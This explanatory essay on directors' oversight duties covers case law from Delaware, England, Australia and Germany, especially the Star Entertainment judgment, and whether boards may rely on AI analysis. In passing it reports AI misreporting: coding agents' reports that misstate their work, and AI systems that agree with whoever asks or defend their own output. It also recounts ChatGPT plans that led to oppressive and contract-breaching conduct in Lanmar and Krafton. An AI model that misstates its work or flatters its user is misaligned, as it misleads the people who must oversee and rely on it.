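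The duty is easy to satisfy. Allen thought only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make directors liable, and he called such claims possibly the hardest to win in company law. In 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders must prove bad faith. They can do so by showing that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. A system set up honestly but badly will usually protect the directors.

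*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a rare case in which such a claim got past the first stage. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, killed three people. Managers had received several earlier warnings about contamination and hygiene. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The directors answered that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough to dismiss the claim, because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself needed some way to monitor it.

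The ruling allowed the case to continue but didn't find the directors liable. It still gives boards a useful test. A director can ask which single failure would harm the company most, and how she would hear about it if the managers preferred not to tell her.

German courts can expect more. The law firm Freshfields describes a ruling that requires every member of a management board to ensure that the company has a working compliance system, even if one member is in charge of it. That member must also regularly find out what internal investigations have discovered and how the company has responded. The defendant appealed, but the Federal Court of Justice never ruled on the question.

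### How strict the duties are

The same careless approval could have quite different consequences in different places:

| Place | Fault that makes a director liable | Who has to prove it | What may protect an honest director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Gross negligence in making a decision, or bad faith in oversight | The challenger | A clause in the company's charter that removes damages for breaches of care |
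| England | Lack of reasonable diligence | The company or its liquidator | A court's power to excuse someone who acted honestly and reasonably |
| Australia | Lack of reasonable care and diligence | The regulator or the company | Reliance on others after an independent assessment |
| Germany | Ordinary negligence, by the high standard expected of managers | The director has to disprove it | Advice that meets the ISION conditions |

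Delaware is the most lenient. According to the state's guide to its company law, courts step in only when directors have "drastically departed" from what a court would expect of a careful person. The state began allowing the charter clauses in 1986, after the Trans Union case had alarmed directors and their insurers. The clauses can't protect a director who was disloyal or acted in bad faith, but a board that repeated Trans Union's mistake today would probably pay nothing.

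Elsewhere, directors may breach their duty more easily and still receive only a light penalty. Hoffmann partly excused D'Jan because, when he signed the form, he was putting only himself and his wife at risk. D'Jan had claimed £102,913 as a creditor of the failed company and had already received 40% of it. He kept that but lost his right to anything more, including a further 20% (about £20,600). In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Middleton fined Centro's chief executive A$30,000 and banned its chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond a public declaration that they had broken the law.

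Critics object that these duties reward paperwork. A court can't observe how hard a director thought, so it looks at the minutes, the reports and the length of the meeting. After the Trans Union decision, boards routinely bought "fairness opinions", in which an investment bank states that a price is fair, even though the court had said the law didn't require them. The bank often earns most of its fee only if the deal goes through. In Australia, the directors' institute asked two barristers, Hodge and Tame, what evidence would help demonstrate active oversight and whether it should appear in board minutes. Those are sensible questions, but a board could produce excellent minutes even if no director learned anything from the discussion.

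The criticism is partly right. If Trans Union's board had met for two days and bought a fairness opinion, it might have won in court and sold the company at the same price. But Centro's committees, charters and formal procedures didn't protect its directors, because Middleton asked whether they had understood the accounts. The German test is also meant to exclude what Strohn calls fig-leaf opinions. He advises directors to write down why they found the advice plausible, partly so that they examine their own reasoning. A false reason is easier to expose than an uninformed signature, but a director who cares only about protecting herself can still invent a reason afterwards.

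### Approving one proposal

These cases can help the finance manager with the 140 pairs of supplier accounts, although she isn't a director and they don't decide what she owes her employer.

She should read the whole list, because she has dealt with many of the suppliers for years and the agent hasn't. Reading only the names would take less than ten minutes at four seconds a pair. She would be comparing a document with what she already knows, which Centro's directors failed to do. If she recognises the two companies in the same building, she will have found the error without opening the 2023 email.

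She should ask the agent where the 0.85 comes from and how many pairs only just reached it. She should also ask "Which of these pairs are most likely to be separate companies?" rather than "Are these all duplicates?", which invites the agent to defend its list. If it replies that it checked the tax numbers, she can ask to see both numbers for every pair.

The proposal also fails a plausibility check, because three obvious misspellings are one-sided evidence for a list of 140. She should have someone other than the agent test the list against the registration numbers in the public register of companies, because the agent's review of its own list would not be independent.

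Her record can be short, as long as she writes it when she approves and includes a claim that could turn out to be wrong. "Reviewed and approved" is too vague. A better note would be: "Read all names. Registration numbers matched for 131 pairs. Removed the other nine. Did not check bank details." If a payment later goes astray, her employer can see what she checked and what she didn't.

The finance manager should refuse if nobody can explain the matching method, if an answer contradicts something she knows, or if she can't get the facts before the deadline. She should also find out who set the deadline. Trans Union's directors never considered adjourning until later that day or asking Pritzker for more time. She could approve the 131 pairs that passed the test and hold back the other nine until someone has looked at them.

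## The Star Entertainment judgment: when managers know more than the board

Centro's directors already had the facts they needed to correct their company's accounts. At Star Entertainment, an Australian casino group, senior managers knew alarming things about an important customer and didn't tell the board. In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, sued seven non-executive directors and four executives, alleging that they had failed to act with reasonable care and diligence. Two of the executives settled. On 5 March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia found the other two liable and dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors. He had to decide what the executives should have told the board and what the directors should have found out themselves.

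### What the managers knew

Junket operators bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and often arrange their credit. The business attracts money launderers because they can exchange cash for chips, gamble a little and take the rest away as apparent winnings. Star's largest junket was Suncity, run by Mr Chau. Suncity's turnover at Star grew from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

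In May 2018 the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, read an email about Salon 95, a private gaming room that Star had given Suncity. *The Star Decision*, an account of the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes people there exchanging cash for chips and producing large quantities of cash. The same month, the accounting firm KPMG reported that Star had no documented way of assessing the money laundering risk from junkets. The directors received only a summary that left out these deficiencies, and were told that management had agreed on actions for every recommendation.

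Bekier received KPMG's full findings on 10 July. When the board met on 26 July, its papers contained only one reference to Suncity and Salon 95, in a report Bekier had written in May, as Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment) [2026] FCA 756*, recounts.

Paula Martin was Star's general counsel and company secretary, and later its chief legal and risk officer. In June 2019 she received a Hong Kong Jockey Club report stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". She didn't tell the board. In July and August, newspapers alleged that organised crime groups, including Suncity, were operating at Crown, a rival casino company. When a newspaper asked Bekier in August why Star still dealt with Suncity, he replied, "Why not?" Star's directors asked for more information about the allegations. One of Martin's staff drafted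 a board paper that covered Suncity and Mr Chau, but Martin removed that material.

Star also misled its bank. The card company China UnionPay didn't allow customers to withdraw money for gambling, but between 2013 and 2019 Star's customers used UnionPay cards to obtain more than A$900 million from cash machines that National Australia Bank ran at the casinos. When the bank asked what the money was for, Star described hotels, restaurants and travel. Martin approved one such email in November 2019, writing that it "looks ok", and Lee found that she knew it was false. In March 2020 Bekier read a letter stating that the transactions had nothing to do with gambling. He accepted at trial that he knew this was untrue, yet he never asked to see what Star had told the bank.

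### Why the two executives were liable

The corporate law specialist Hanrahan (2026) reports in *ASIC and The Star* that Bekier was liable on four of the seven claims against him and Martin on all three against her. Bekier knew that the risks were higher than the board papers suggested. A reasonable chief executive would have noticed what was missing from the papers, told the directors, and recommended that Star at least suspend its dealings with Suncity until it had satisfactory information about Mr Chau.

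Bekier tried to rely on Australia's version of the business judgment rule, but the defence failed because he had never made a conscious decision about Suncity. According to *When Management Fails the Board*, an analysis by the law firm Ashurst, the judge added that Bekier couldn't have been appropriately informed when he hadn't shared important information with the board.

Lawyers Weekly's *The case against Star's chief legal officer* reports that Martin argued that reporting such matters to the board wasn't her role and that Bekier already knew about them. She also argued that the board's request about Crown limited what she had to tell it. The judge rejected these arguments. Her client was the company, not its chief executive, and she could go directly to the chairman. If she knew of a serious risk and knew that nobody had raised it with the board, she had to speak up.

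But she didn't have to tell the board what to do. ASIC had claimed that she should have stopped Star from dealing with the junkets, or recommended that the board do so, but the judge held that a general counsel has no general duty to make such recommendations. Her job was to give the board the facts and clear advice about the risks, so that the directors could decide.

In June 2026 the court set penalties for the two executives who had gone to trial. The other two had agreed theirs with ASIC in 2025:

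| Executive | How the case ended | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Trial | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | Trial | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Settlement | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | Settlement | A$60,000 | 9 months |

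Bekier and Martin must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. ASIC had asked for penalties of A$1.3 million for Bekier and A$1.1 million for Martin. Lee would have imposed larger penalties, but he thought ASIC had been so generous to Hawkins and Theodore that a much bigger gap would be unfair. Martin's ban is longer than Bekier's because she didn't oppose the seven years that ASIC wanted. Neither had enriched themselves, and *ASIC v Bekier*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz, points out that courts have usually kept penalties of this size for conduct worse than negligence. Both filed appeals on 14 July, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

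### Why the directors were not liable

The non-executive directors had approved higher credit limits for two junket operators, Mr Qin in November 2017 and Mr Chau in February 2018. They did this by circular resolution, which lets directors approve something without meeting. ASIC argued that they should have used these decisions to ask whether Star ought to deal with either man.

The directors had reason to think the risks were under control. Both men were long-standing customers. In December 2016 an independent report for the casino regulator had found Star's systems for managing junket risks adequate, and the government's anti-money-laundering agency had completed a positive review in 2017. The judge held that the directors acted appropriately in considering whether the operators could repay the credit, and in assuming that managers would tell them about any serious concern over the operators'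 honesty.

Australian directors may rely on managers without verifying what they are told, unless they know, or would know with ordinary care, something that should make a careful person suspicious. *Section 180 in action*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, calls this the need for a "red flag". ASIC tried to avoid this requirement by pointing to the damaging background information that the directors would have received if they had asked. The judge rejected this argument because what the directors would have learned by asking can't show that they should have asked.

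Likewise, the finance manager couldn't have used the contents of the 2023 email about the two suppliers to decide whether to look for it. Anyone judging her would have to start from what was on her screen, such as the one-sided sample of three pairs.

The most awkward evidence for Star's directors was in the 235-page board pack for December 2017. It included a paper on Mr Qin that one of them had requested after the board approved his credit. An appendix to the paper noted his reported detention in China in 2012 over alleged money laundering, but the paper didn't draw attention to it. The directors argued that nobody could realistically absorb everything in packs of this size. The judge rejected that excuse but still found that what they knew did not oblige them to investigate further. This seems generous, because a reported detention five years earlier, though not proof of a crime, is a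 good reason to ask about a man to whom the company has just extended more credit.

The directors also chose not to give evidence at trial, so ASIC had to prove its case mainly from documents and couldn't cross-examine them about what they had read or why they hadn't asked more. The judge didn't hold that choice against them.

Justice Lee still criticized the directors. He wrote that he couldn't review the material "without a sense of disquiet", and that the minutes contained little sign of directors demanding explanations from managers. The one notable exception was Richard Sheppard, who had questioned how Star evaluated credit. Practice Source's *Star's former CEO and lawyer broke Corporations Act* (2026) reports the judge's remark that journalists and a public inquiry, rather than Star's board or managers, had exposed the extent of the company's problems. In his penalty judgment, Lee warned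 against taking the dismissal of the claims as approval of how the board had worked.

ASIC decided not to appeal against the dismissal. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) describes the case as the first against a board over its oversight of non-financial risk.

### The regulator's dilemma

ASIC had to argue that the executives failed to tell the board about the risks, and also that the directors should have recognised those risks from what they were told. The better it proved the first claim, the weaker the second became. The judge acknowledged this tension. In simplified form, the two claims fit together like this:

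| What the board papers reveal | Case against managers who knew of the risk | Case against directors who asked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole risk, clearly | Weak | Strong |
| Enough to make a careful reader suspicious | Strong | Strong |
| Nothing suspicious | Strong | Weak |

ASIC could win against both the managers and the directors only in the middle case, by showing that managers left out important facts, but not so many that what they told the board looked harmless. This isn't impossible, and Hanrahan stresses that courts must consider management and oversight failures separately. But the managers largely determine which row of the table a company is in. A manager who hides a problem completely behaves worse and also gives the directors a better defence.

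A regulator might avoid some of the difficulty by suing directors for tolerating bad information in general, rather than for missing a particular danger. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case made such a claim when he complained that the ice cream company's board had no way of hearing about food safety. Star's board had accepted long, late papers, and a claim about that would not have depended on what any one paper left out. ASIC would still have had to prove that the board's habits exposed Star to a foreseeable harm. The judge considered only the claims ASIC had made.

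### Controlling the papers and speaking up

Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* mentions board packs of 300 to 700 pages, and some of Star's arrived minutes before a meeting. At two minutes a page, 500 pages would take nearly 17 hours to read. As in the Centro case, the judge held that a board can control what it receives, and he complained of "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs". He also accepted that AI could help directors understand their papers, as long as it doesn't replace their own reading and judgment.

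According to Ashurst, managers should not include everything just to protect themselves from criticism, and should present serious risks so that directors notice them. The chairman and company secretary have to make sure the board gets enough information and enough time to discuss it. A board can enforce this by refusing to vote on a paper that arrives late or mentions the worst risk only in an appendix. Similarly, the finance manager could send back any list that doesn't put the most doubtful pairs first.

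Controlling the papers won't help if the important fact isn't in them. The duty to speak matters more in that case, because an approver can't ask about a document she doesn't know exists. Under the Star ruling, someone who knows of a serious risk must tell the board even if the chief executive also knows, and even if the directors asked a narrower question. If everyone could assume that somebody else had passed on the warning, the board might never hear it.

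A duty to disclose deters people only if they expect someone to discover what they left out. Star's executives had such a duty and still kept quiet. The penalties came eight years after Bekier read the email about Salon 95, and might never have come without the journalists and the inquiry.

### When oversight fails and nobody on the board is liable

The ruling leaves a gap, because a board that asks few questions may receive few warnings, and without warnings the directors have a good defence. The judge was right to avoid hindsight, since almost any disaster looks preventable once people know which question would have exposed it. But directors can have good reason to ask questions even when they don't suspect a specific problem.

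Suppose a hidden problem would cost a company A$200 million, and asking a direct question would cost A$1,000 of people's time and have a 50% chance of exposing it. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of such a problem is above one in 100,000. Directors could think of thousands of unlikely dangers and can't ask about them all, so it's reasonable that they aren't legally at fault for missing an obscure one. But money laundering isn't an obscure danger at a casino, which the judge called a "singularly high-risk context".

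Directors who want to oversee a business, and not just avoid liability, should therefore ask about its main dangers before anything looks wrong. Star's board could have asked every year for the most serious complaint anyone had made about each large junket, and arranged to hear it from the person who made it. If the directors had asked at their July 2018 meeting, Bekier would have had to tell them about the Salon 95 email or lie.

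## Whether directors may rely on an AI as they rely on managers

Directors can trust managers without checking everything partly because managers have much to lose by misleading them. If Matthias Bekier had lied to Star's board about Salon 95, he would have risked his job, a larger penalty and a longer ban. Courts cannot punish the AI systems that now produce some of the analysis managers bring to boards.

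### What makes a manager's word worth relying on

A manager owes duties to the company. As the Star case established, he may have to report a serious risk even if no director asks about it, and a court can penalise him if he doesn't. Directors can also question him, and he knows they may remind him of his answer a year later.

An AI has no legal duties, because the law imposes duties only on people and organisations. Its developer can train it to report risks, and the company using it can instruct it to, but nobody can fine it or ban it if it fails. The company can switch to another supplier, which gives developers some reason to make their systems reliable. But losing one customer matters much less to a large developer than losing A$700,000 and being banned for six years would matter to a chief executive.

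An AI is most comparable to a manager in answering directors' questions, and in some ways it does better. Directors can ask it as many questions as they like at any hour, and it can redo a valuation with different assumptions in seconds. However, its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, just as coding agents' reports sometimes misstate their work. Its firmness under questioning is also weaker evidence that it is right. A finance chief who is asked "Are you sure?" has to consider what will happen to him if he says yes and is wrong. An AI can stand by its answer, or drop it because the question sounded doubtful, without facing any personal consequences.

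### What courts said about AI in 2026

Justice Lee discussed directors' use of AI in his Star judgment. He didn't need these remarks to decide the case, as Shadow AI Watch (2026) points out, so other courts don't have to follow them. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorsed the remarks in his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and said they were the first of their kind in any Australian judgment.

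Lee wrote that any use of AI should be "controlled and transparent", and that boards should adopt formal policies instead of tolerating informal use. He still expects directors to read and judge for themselves, so an AI summary that leaves out something important probably won't excuse a director.

In two other cases, people followed ChatGPT's advice and lost in court. The Supreme Court of New South Wales decided one of them, *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, on 10 July 2026. Lanmar was a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees and three directors, who each controlled a third of the shares. Two of the directors, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, thought the third, Drew Landes, wasn't contributing enough. They asked ChatGPT how to force him out, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

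Cole and Cooper, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, describe the document the two directors got, which was called "HR problem resolution". It treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director and part-owner. It also suggested moving business to companies that excluded him, which could have breached the two directors' duties to Lanmar. Over several months, the two directors excluded Landes from a major naval tender, demanded control of the finances and told the company's bankers not to speak to him.

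The court accepted that they may have genuinely believed he was underperforming. It still found their conduct oppressive, meaning unfair to a shareholder, because they had shut him out without giving him a chance to sell his shares on reasonable terms. It appointed a receiver to sell all of Lanmar's shares, including their own.

Drebber and O'Connor could have noticed that something was wrong without legal training, because they knew Landes wasn't an employee. The plan's last step would even have made him "more of a passive shareholder", an odd role for an employee. Like Centro's directors, they failed to compare a document with what they already knew.

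The other case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), involved more money. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* for US$500 million, and agreed to pay up to US$250 million more if certain conditions were met. QLS Proctor's *The price of 'free' legal advice* (2026) reports that Krafton later fired the studio's leaders on the advice of ChatGPT rather than its lawyers. ChatGPT's plan combined legal and financial pressure with softer incentives. Krafton also locked key employees out of its publishing platform and put its own representatives on the studio's board, according to Stites & Harbison's *Buyer's Use of AI Backfires*. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the court found Krafton in breach of the purchase agreement and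 gave the studio's chief executive his job back.

Neither case settled whether a director may rely on an AI. One was about unfairness to a shareholder and the other about a broken contract, and both defendants would probably have lost even if a human consultant had given them the same advice. But the cases show the risk of asking an AI for help with a plan one already favours. They also illustrate Bell's point that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain a director's exchanges with an AI and use them in cross-examination.

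### Delegation and reliance in Australian law

Bell finds that the rules protecting Australian directors fit AI badly. Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, an employee or "any other person", but an AI isn't legally a person. The presumption that a director relied reasonably on advice also applies only to advice from people. The director must also assess the advice independently, which is hard if nobody knows what data or reasoning produced it.

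A director is better protected if a human expert uses the AI and takes responsibility for the result. Bell suggests that the director may then need good reason to think the expert is competent at using AI as well as in their own field. Bell leaves open what happens if an employee passes the whole task to an AI, because a court might treat that as delegation to a machine.

The business judgment rule requires directors to make a conscious decision and rationally believe that it serves the company. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation. The director needs reasons for her decision, but they don't have to convince the court. A director who understands the AI's argument, tests it and accepts it should therefore be in a much better position, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

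Bell also suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI for a board paper, how they verified the results and whether they consider them reliable. This is a good idea because it makes someone with legal duties answerable for the AI's work. But the manager may not understand the analysis much better than the directors do. If he vouches for a 300-page AI report that he hasn't tested, the board can hold him responsible but still doesn't know whether the report is reliable.

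### Whether the decision is still the board's own

Directors may also face liability for not using AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that as AI gets cheaper and more accurate, courts may stop treating decisions made without it as properly informed. Trans Union's directors sold their company at a short meeting. An AI could now produce a rough valuation in that time, so a board that sold without a valuation today would have even less of an excuse.

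Helleringer and Möslein accept that directors may weigh the cost of information against its benefit, and that predictions are of little use where there is no relevant past data. They cite research in which, even for hiring executives, 70% of the variation in performance remained unexplained. Bell worries that a duty to consult everything an AI could find would be too prescriptive. He would ask whether the board had enough reliable information to decide. This seems the better test because it doesn't depend on which tools the board used.

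When a board uses AI, it may be unclear who made the decision. Company law has treated spreadsheets as tools and human experts as people whom directors can question. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, argues that AI fits neither category. In her example, a board considering a stock market listing uses an AI to predict the share price. The prediction might depend on the company's credit rating, but also on the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine. A director who suspects a flaw could ask a human expert why a factor matters, but the AI may be unable to give a causal explanation.

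This objection is strongest for systems that produce only a number. Current language models can set out a valuation line by line, and a director can change any line and see how the result changes. She can then check the valuation without knowing how the model works, though she can't be sure that it includes everything relevant.

Langenbucher suggests that courts' scrutiny should depend on how far a decision is a business judgment and how much of its core the board delegates to the AI. If an AI suggests a new antibiotic and the board funds the research, knowing that the suggestion may be wrong, the decision is clearly the board's. She is less sure about a board that is uneasy about the AI's candidate for a vacant seat but appoints the candidate anyway because it thinks the AI is a better judge.

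Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts defer to directors because directors, even when they are wrong, mainly make their own decisions. If an opaque system effectively decides, that reason disappears, and the business judgment rule may protect directors who have given up their role. Montagnani and Passador would keep the rule for boards that can demonstrate real engagement, for instance with records of their deliberations and of when they disagreed with the AI.

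They also fear that the paperwork the EU's AI Act requires could turn oversight into a formality, but their own remedy carries the same risk. A note describing how the result changed when the directors altered one of the AI's assumptions would be better evidence of oversight than a note that they "considered" its report.

Deciding to adopt AI carries much less legal risk for directors than relying on its advice. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that adoption decisions are hard to challenge under the duty to act in the company's best interests, because shareholders can rarely bring a claim and judges avoid second-guessing business strategy. A challenge might succeed if a director never considered the company's interests at all, or hid an audit that had found faults in the system. Directors who buy an AI system to analyse acquisitions therefore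 face little risk from the purchase itself, and more from approving an acquisition merely because the system recommended it.

### Putting an AI on the board

Some scholars would go further and let an AI be a director. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), a law article by Zhaoyi Li, proposes using AI as independent directors alongside human ones. The appeal is that an AI can read all 700 pages of a board pack and has no friendship with the chief executive or director's fee to protect. Martin Petrin, whom Bell quotes, predicts that a single AI will eventually replace both the board and management.

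That prediction is a good argument against appointing AI directors. If one system both runs the company and supervises it, an error in the first role will probably recur in the second. Shareholders also couldn't recover their losses from an AI director or have it banned. Australian law currently rules out AI directors by requiring every director to be an individual aged at least 18.

But an AI can have real authority without a board seat. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called Vital observer status on its board, with no vote. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make any investment that Vital didn't support. The directors kept formal authority over every investment, but the agreement essentially gave Vital a veto, as Bell observes.

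### Testing an AI adviser against the ISION conditions

The German conditions for relying on a legal adviser are a useful test for AI because they concern the quality of the advice as well as who gives it. The first condition is that the adviser must have all the facts and documents. An AI can meet this more easily than a lawyer because it can read a company's whole archive, but it may answer without noticing that something is missing. If Lanmar's directors had asked a lawyer about removing Landes, the lawyer would probably have wanted to see the company's constitution first. Before an AI answers, a director can ask it what it needs to see, then check a log of the files it opened to confirm that it read them.

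An AI can't meet the second condition, professional qualification, if that means a licence. A company can still test the AI's competence on questions with known answers. This works for narrow tasks, such as finding a particular clause in a contract, but works badly for judging whether an acquisition is wise, because even a large company makes too few acquisitions to test the AI on. For such questions, a qualified person should review the advice and take responsibility for it.

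The adviser must also be independent. A bank that writes a fairness opinion often earns a fee if the deal goes through. An AI doesn't, but its developer may have commercial interests, and Montagnani and Passador expect courts to require directors to look into these, as courts already do when human advisers have conflicts. Managers can also influence the answer by how they phrase the question, and an AI may agree with whoever is asking. The board should put its own question in neutral words, without revealing what management wants, to a system that didn't help prepare the proposal. A new session with the same model is a poor second opinion because it may well repeat the first session's mistakes.

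The director must carry out the last condition, the plausibility check, herself. AI makes this harder because she is supposed to look for contradictions and superficial reasoning, and bad advice from an AI may have neither. Bell compares AI's confidence and clear language to those of the most accomplished fraudsters. The director should therefore trace several important claims to the original documents instead of judging the advice by how well it reads.

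Even if an AI passed all these tests, courts might hesitate to excuse a director who relied on it. When a law firm gives bad advice, the company can usually seek compensation from the firm. If a court excused the director and the AI's developer had excluded liability in its contract, the company would bear the whole loss.

### When the chief executive asks an AI instead of the board

AI may also affect what a chief executive tells the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) presents an economic model in which a chief executive who finds a possible deal but can't assess it can ask the board for help or privately ask an AI. The board gives better advice, but asking reveals that she couldn't assess the deal herself, and an independent board may replace her.

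Suppose she gets a $1 million bonus if her assessment is right, the board's advice is right 90% of the time, and keeping her job is worth $2 million to her. Without AI, the board's help is worth $900,000 to her on average, so she asks as long as this carries less than a 45% risk of dismissal. An AI that solves half of the problems she can't solve is worth $500,000 to her and carries no risk. The board's help is then worth only $400,000 more than the AI's, and she asks only if the risk is below 20%:

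| Share of her unsolved problems that the AI solves | Extra value to her of asking the board | Highest risk of dismissal at which she asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | 45% |
| 50% | $400,000 | 20% |
| 80% | $100,000 | 5% |

Shareholders have to choose a friendlier board to keep her asking, so weak chief executives stay longer. The company can pay them less because their jobs are safer, so they gain nothing, and the company loses value. AI that only improves the chief executive's own skills also leads to friendlier boards and lower pay in the model, but it makes the company more valuable. The overall effect of AI could therefore be to raise or lower the company's value. Giving the board AI as well reduces the loss of independence, but reverses it only if AI helps directors considerably more than it helps the chief executive.

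The model isn't based on data from real boards. Some of its assumptions suggest remedies. It assumes that nobody can see whether the chief executive has used AI. A company could log what she asks an AI on its own systems, though she could still use her phone. The model also caps severance pay. With a high enough payment, she would have less reason to fear dismissal, and shareholders could keep a more independent board.

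Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions and became more confident, but were right less often. This suggests that AI can make people less willing to admit ignorance even when their jobs aren't at risk. A chief executive might therefore stop consulting the board because she no longer realises she needs help.

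### Whether AI can narrow the board's information gap

Directors can use AI too. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* suggests using it to find anomalies in board packs, or to find out whether an earlier board considered a similar acquisition. In a PwC survey of 638 American directors that Bell cites, 35% said their boards had made AI part of their oversight. Star's directors could have asked an AI which facts in their 235-page pack would most worry a regulator, and it might have pointed them to Mr Qin's reported detention.

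This makes up for directors' limited attention and understanding, but an AI that reads only what managers provide can't reveal what they leave out. The email about Salon 95 wasn't in Star's July 2018 board pack, so an AI analysing the pack couldn't have found it. The board's AI would have needed to search the company's own complaints, audit reports and correspondence. Helleringer and Möslein expect AI to strengthen boards' monitoring, for instance by predicting where employees might break rules.

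A system with that much access would be the best answer to Ferreira and Li, because directors would depend less on what the chief executive chose to share. It still couldn't find a doubt she had confided only to an outside chatbot. Some directors may not want such a system, because ignoring forty of its warnings would leave them in a worse legal position than if they had never received any.

### Approving an acquisition that an AI analysed

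A distributor of dental supplies wants to buy a smaller rival for $90 million. Its AI agent has read 30,000 of the seller's documents and values the rival at $100 million. The chief executive recommends the purchase, and the directors receive a 40-page paper ten days before they vote.

The agent expects the rival to produce $6 million in cash next year and 4% more each year after that. The company wants a 10% annual return, so the value is

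$6 million / (0.10 − 0.04) = $100 million.

With growth of 3%, the value falls to about $86 million. The price is too high if growth is below about 3.3%. The purchase also depends on the rival's largest customer, which provides a fifth of the cash. If that customer leaves, the value drops to $80 million even with 4% growth. The directors can work this out without reading the 30,000 documents, and can then look into the growth forecast and whether the customer is likely to stay.

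Before the meeting, they should see:

- the instructions managers gave the agent, including whether these mentioned the price or that managers wanted the deal
- a log of the documents it opened, and of any it couldn't read or the seller withheld
- the source of each important assumption, and the value at which it would make the purchase a mistake
- the strongest case against the deal, from a person or a different AI system that hasn't seen the recommendation
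- the ten largest customer contracts, with a lawyer's note on whether customers can leave if the rival changes hands
- the name of the manager who vouches for the analysis, and a list of what he checked himself.

They should then question the people responsible, and ask the agent to redo its calculations during the meeting:

| Who should answer | Question | Why the board should ask |
|---|---|---|
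| Chief executive | What did you think the rival was worth before you saw the AI's figure? | She may have no view of her own |
| Chief executive | What worried you enough to ask an AI about it, and what did it answer? | She may have taken her doubts to the AI instead of the board |
| Finance chief | Where did the 4% come from, and how fast has the rival grown? | The figure may be the seller's own forecast |
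| Lawyer | Which contracts did you read yourself? | She may be relying on the AI's summary |
| AI agent | What would the rival be worth with 3% growth and without its largest customer? | Both problems could happen together |

The answer to the last question is about $69 million. Suppose the finance chief admits that the 4% came from the seller, and that the rival has grown by only 3% a year. Unless somebody gives a good reason to expect faster growth, the directors should refuse to pay $90 million. They could authorise an offer below $86 million, on condition that the largest customer first agrees in writing to stay. The minutes should record that they changed the growth rate from 4% to 3%, and why.
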